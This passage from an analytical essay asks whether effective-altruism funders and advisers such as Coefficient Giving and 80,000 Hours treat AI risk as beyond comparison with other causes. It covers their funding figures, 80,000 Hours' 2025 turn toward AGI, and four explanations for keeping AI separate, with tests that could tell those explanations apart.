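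Open Philanthropy also applies the looser standard outside AI. It made small early grants to campaigners for new housing in American cities long before anyone could tell whether they would succeed, and Berger counts this among its biggest wins. It has also funded scientific research and political advocacy for the global poor. If it accepts weak evidence wherever strong evidence is unavailable, accepting weak evidence for AI projects does not show that it treats them as sacred.

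### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours made the largest recent move away from comparing causes. After years of helping people choose among them, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it intended to put its new effort into making the arrival of AGI go well, and to do little or no research on careers in other areas. It would keep its existing articles available, and its job board would still list other roles, though fewer.

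80,000 Hours gave three main reasons for focusing more on AGI. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed, and that it was well placed to bring more people into a field where few were working. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and said it was responding to events and its values had not changed.

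80,000 Hours also acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected, and it called its decision a bet that might not pay off. It did not think that everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for reversing the strategy, but planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. That plan amounts to a promise to stay open to changing course, which outsiders could check if 80,000 Hours published the signs.

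Many readers regretted the decision, including some who agreed with 80,000 Hours about AI. One thought 80,000 Hours should have started a separate organization for AGI, since newcomers could not quickly replace a careers service with thirteen years of experience and public trust. The reader also argued that a world close to AGI would still need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, whether or not those specialists believed the forecasts. A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but that the existing one did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* accepts that the change may be justified but objects to the lack of transparency and consultation.

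A more fundamental complaint was that 80,000 Hours had in effect declared the comparison of causes finished. Arden Koehler, who has worked there, replied that organizations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. This is partly fair, since nobody accuses a malaria charity of dogmatism for working only on malaria. But its donors can rely on someone else to check whether malaria is still the best use of their money. 80,000 Hours used to help do that checking, and MacAskill has noticed that few people in the movement still do. Even if 80,000 Hours chose AI after an honest comparison, the movement is now less likely to notice if AI stops being the best choice.

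80,000 Hours' decision is also not fully independent of Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving was for years the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, which disclosed this when introducing the interview with Berger.

### Where members and funders put their money

The movement as a whole has not treated AI as the only cause that matters. In the 2024 survey, the average respondent wanted about 35 per cent of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, slightly more than the 30 per cent that Moore estimates catastrophic risks received in 2025. Global health received about half, considerably more than respondents wanted.

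AI's share is probably rising fast. The table gives estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin* for the larger funders of AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
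| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $535 million | $1.75 billion |

The table's figures are rough guesses, some grants may appear twice, and not every funder listed belongs to the movement. The forecast for Coefficient Giving is especially doubtful, since Berger wrote in March 2026 that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. But some of its grants have become very large. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* mentions one of $160 million, Coefficient Giving's biggest ever for AI safety and more than its whole technical safety programme gave away in 2025.

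AI spending has grown without cuts to global health. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends, an increase that followed deep cuts in government aid. It also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries build health systems that do not depend on foreign money. Berger reported that nearly every part of the organization had a larger budget for 2026, and that it was focusing less on small trade-offs between them. The increases for health show that AI has not absorbed all the funding, but they don't show what Coefficient Giving would do if it had to cut one budget to protect another.

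### Four explanations of the separation

Funders and advisers mostly keep AI separate from other causes, and treating AI risk as sacred is only one possible reason. It would explain why AI budgets keep rising, why no funder has published a level of estimated AI risk below which it would cut its budget, and why the evidence behind AI grants would not satisfy a health funder. But it does not easily explain the prizes for sceptics, a chief executive who describes his own former doubts, or a longtermist team that left money unspent.

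Coefficient Giving says it divides its money among causes as a hedge, which accounts well for its supporting hen welfare, bednets and AI safety at once. Hedging can't explain why 80,000 Hours concentrated on one cause. It is also hard to test, because Coefficient Giving has no formula for dividing its money, so almost any split could be a hedge, including one that people chose out of reverence for a cause.

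80,000 Hours fits a third explanation better, that people compared the causes, reached an answer and then specialized. Few AI safety researchers could do their jobs well if they had to compare their field with malaria prevention every month. But a comparison goes out of date. AI risk ranked highly in 2016 partly because hardly anyone was working on it, and funders now spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it. 80,000 Hours could argue that the prospect of AGI arriving sooner makes up for this, and that the field is still small relative to the problem. Specialists who rely on an old ranking need somebody to check that argument from time to time.

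The lack of measurable outcomes explains why funders judge AI projects by intuition, and why they are equally relaxed about evidence in other speculative fields. It explains less well why they do not attempt even a rough comparison. Rethink Priorities made one by stating its assumptions, and the results sometimes favoured bednets or helping hens. Poor measurement is also no reason to spend more on AI, so funders who increased their AI budgets must have had some other reason.

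Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of the same organization. They differ in what they predict if circumstances change.

| Explanation | If credible estimates of AI risk fell tenfold | If researchers could measure what AI grants achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sacralization | Budgets stay the same and people find new reasons for them | Funders compare AI grants only with one another |
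| Hedging | AI's share shrinks but does not disappear | Shares shift modestly |
| Specialization after a comparison | Specialists reopen the comparison and some change fields | Advisers use the results to check the old ranking |
| Lack of measurable outcomes | Funders adjust slowly and by intuition | Funders start comparing AI grants with health grants |

Researchers could test for sacralization now by giving the same grantmakers matched proposals on AI, pandemics and housing policy, each with equally weak evidence and an equally large possible benefit. If poor measurement is the problem, grantmakers should treat all three alike. If they forgave gaps in the AI proposal that they criticized in the others, sacralization would become more plausible, although grantmakers who believed AI work was more valuable might do the same. Researchers could help separate these two explanations by asking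 grantmakers for the reason behind each decision, then checking whether the decision changes when that reason no longer applies.

The rapid growth in AI safety funding is already providing another test. If Karnofsky's guess still holds, and ten times the money does only twice the good, then tripling the field's funding would cut the value of the next dollar by more than half. A funder that compares causes should then send more of its new money elsewhere, unless it can show that good projects have multiplied as fast as the funding. In his letter, Berger makes such a case for 2025, when safety research had become easier to do. Funders will have to make it again for the much larger sums expected in 2026, and outsiders can observe whether they try.
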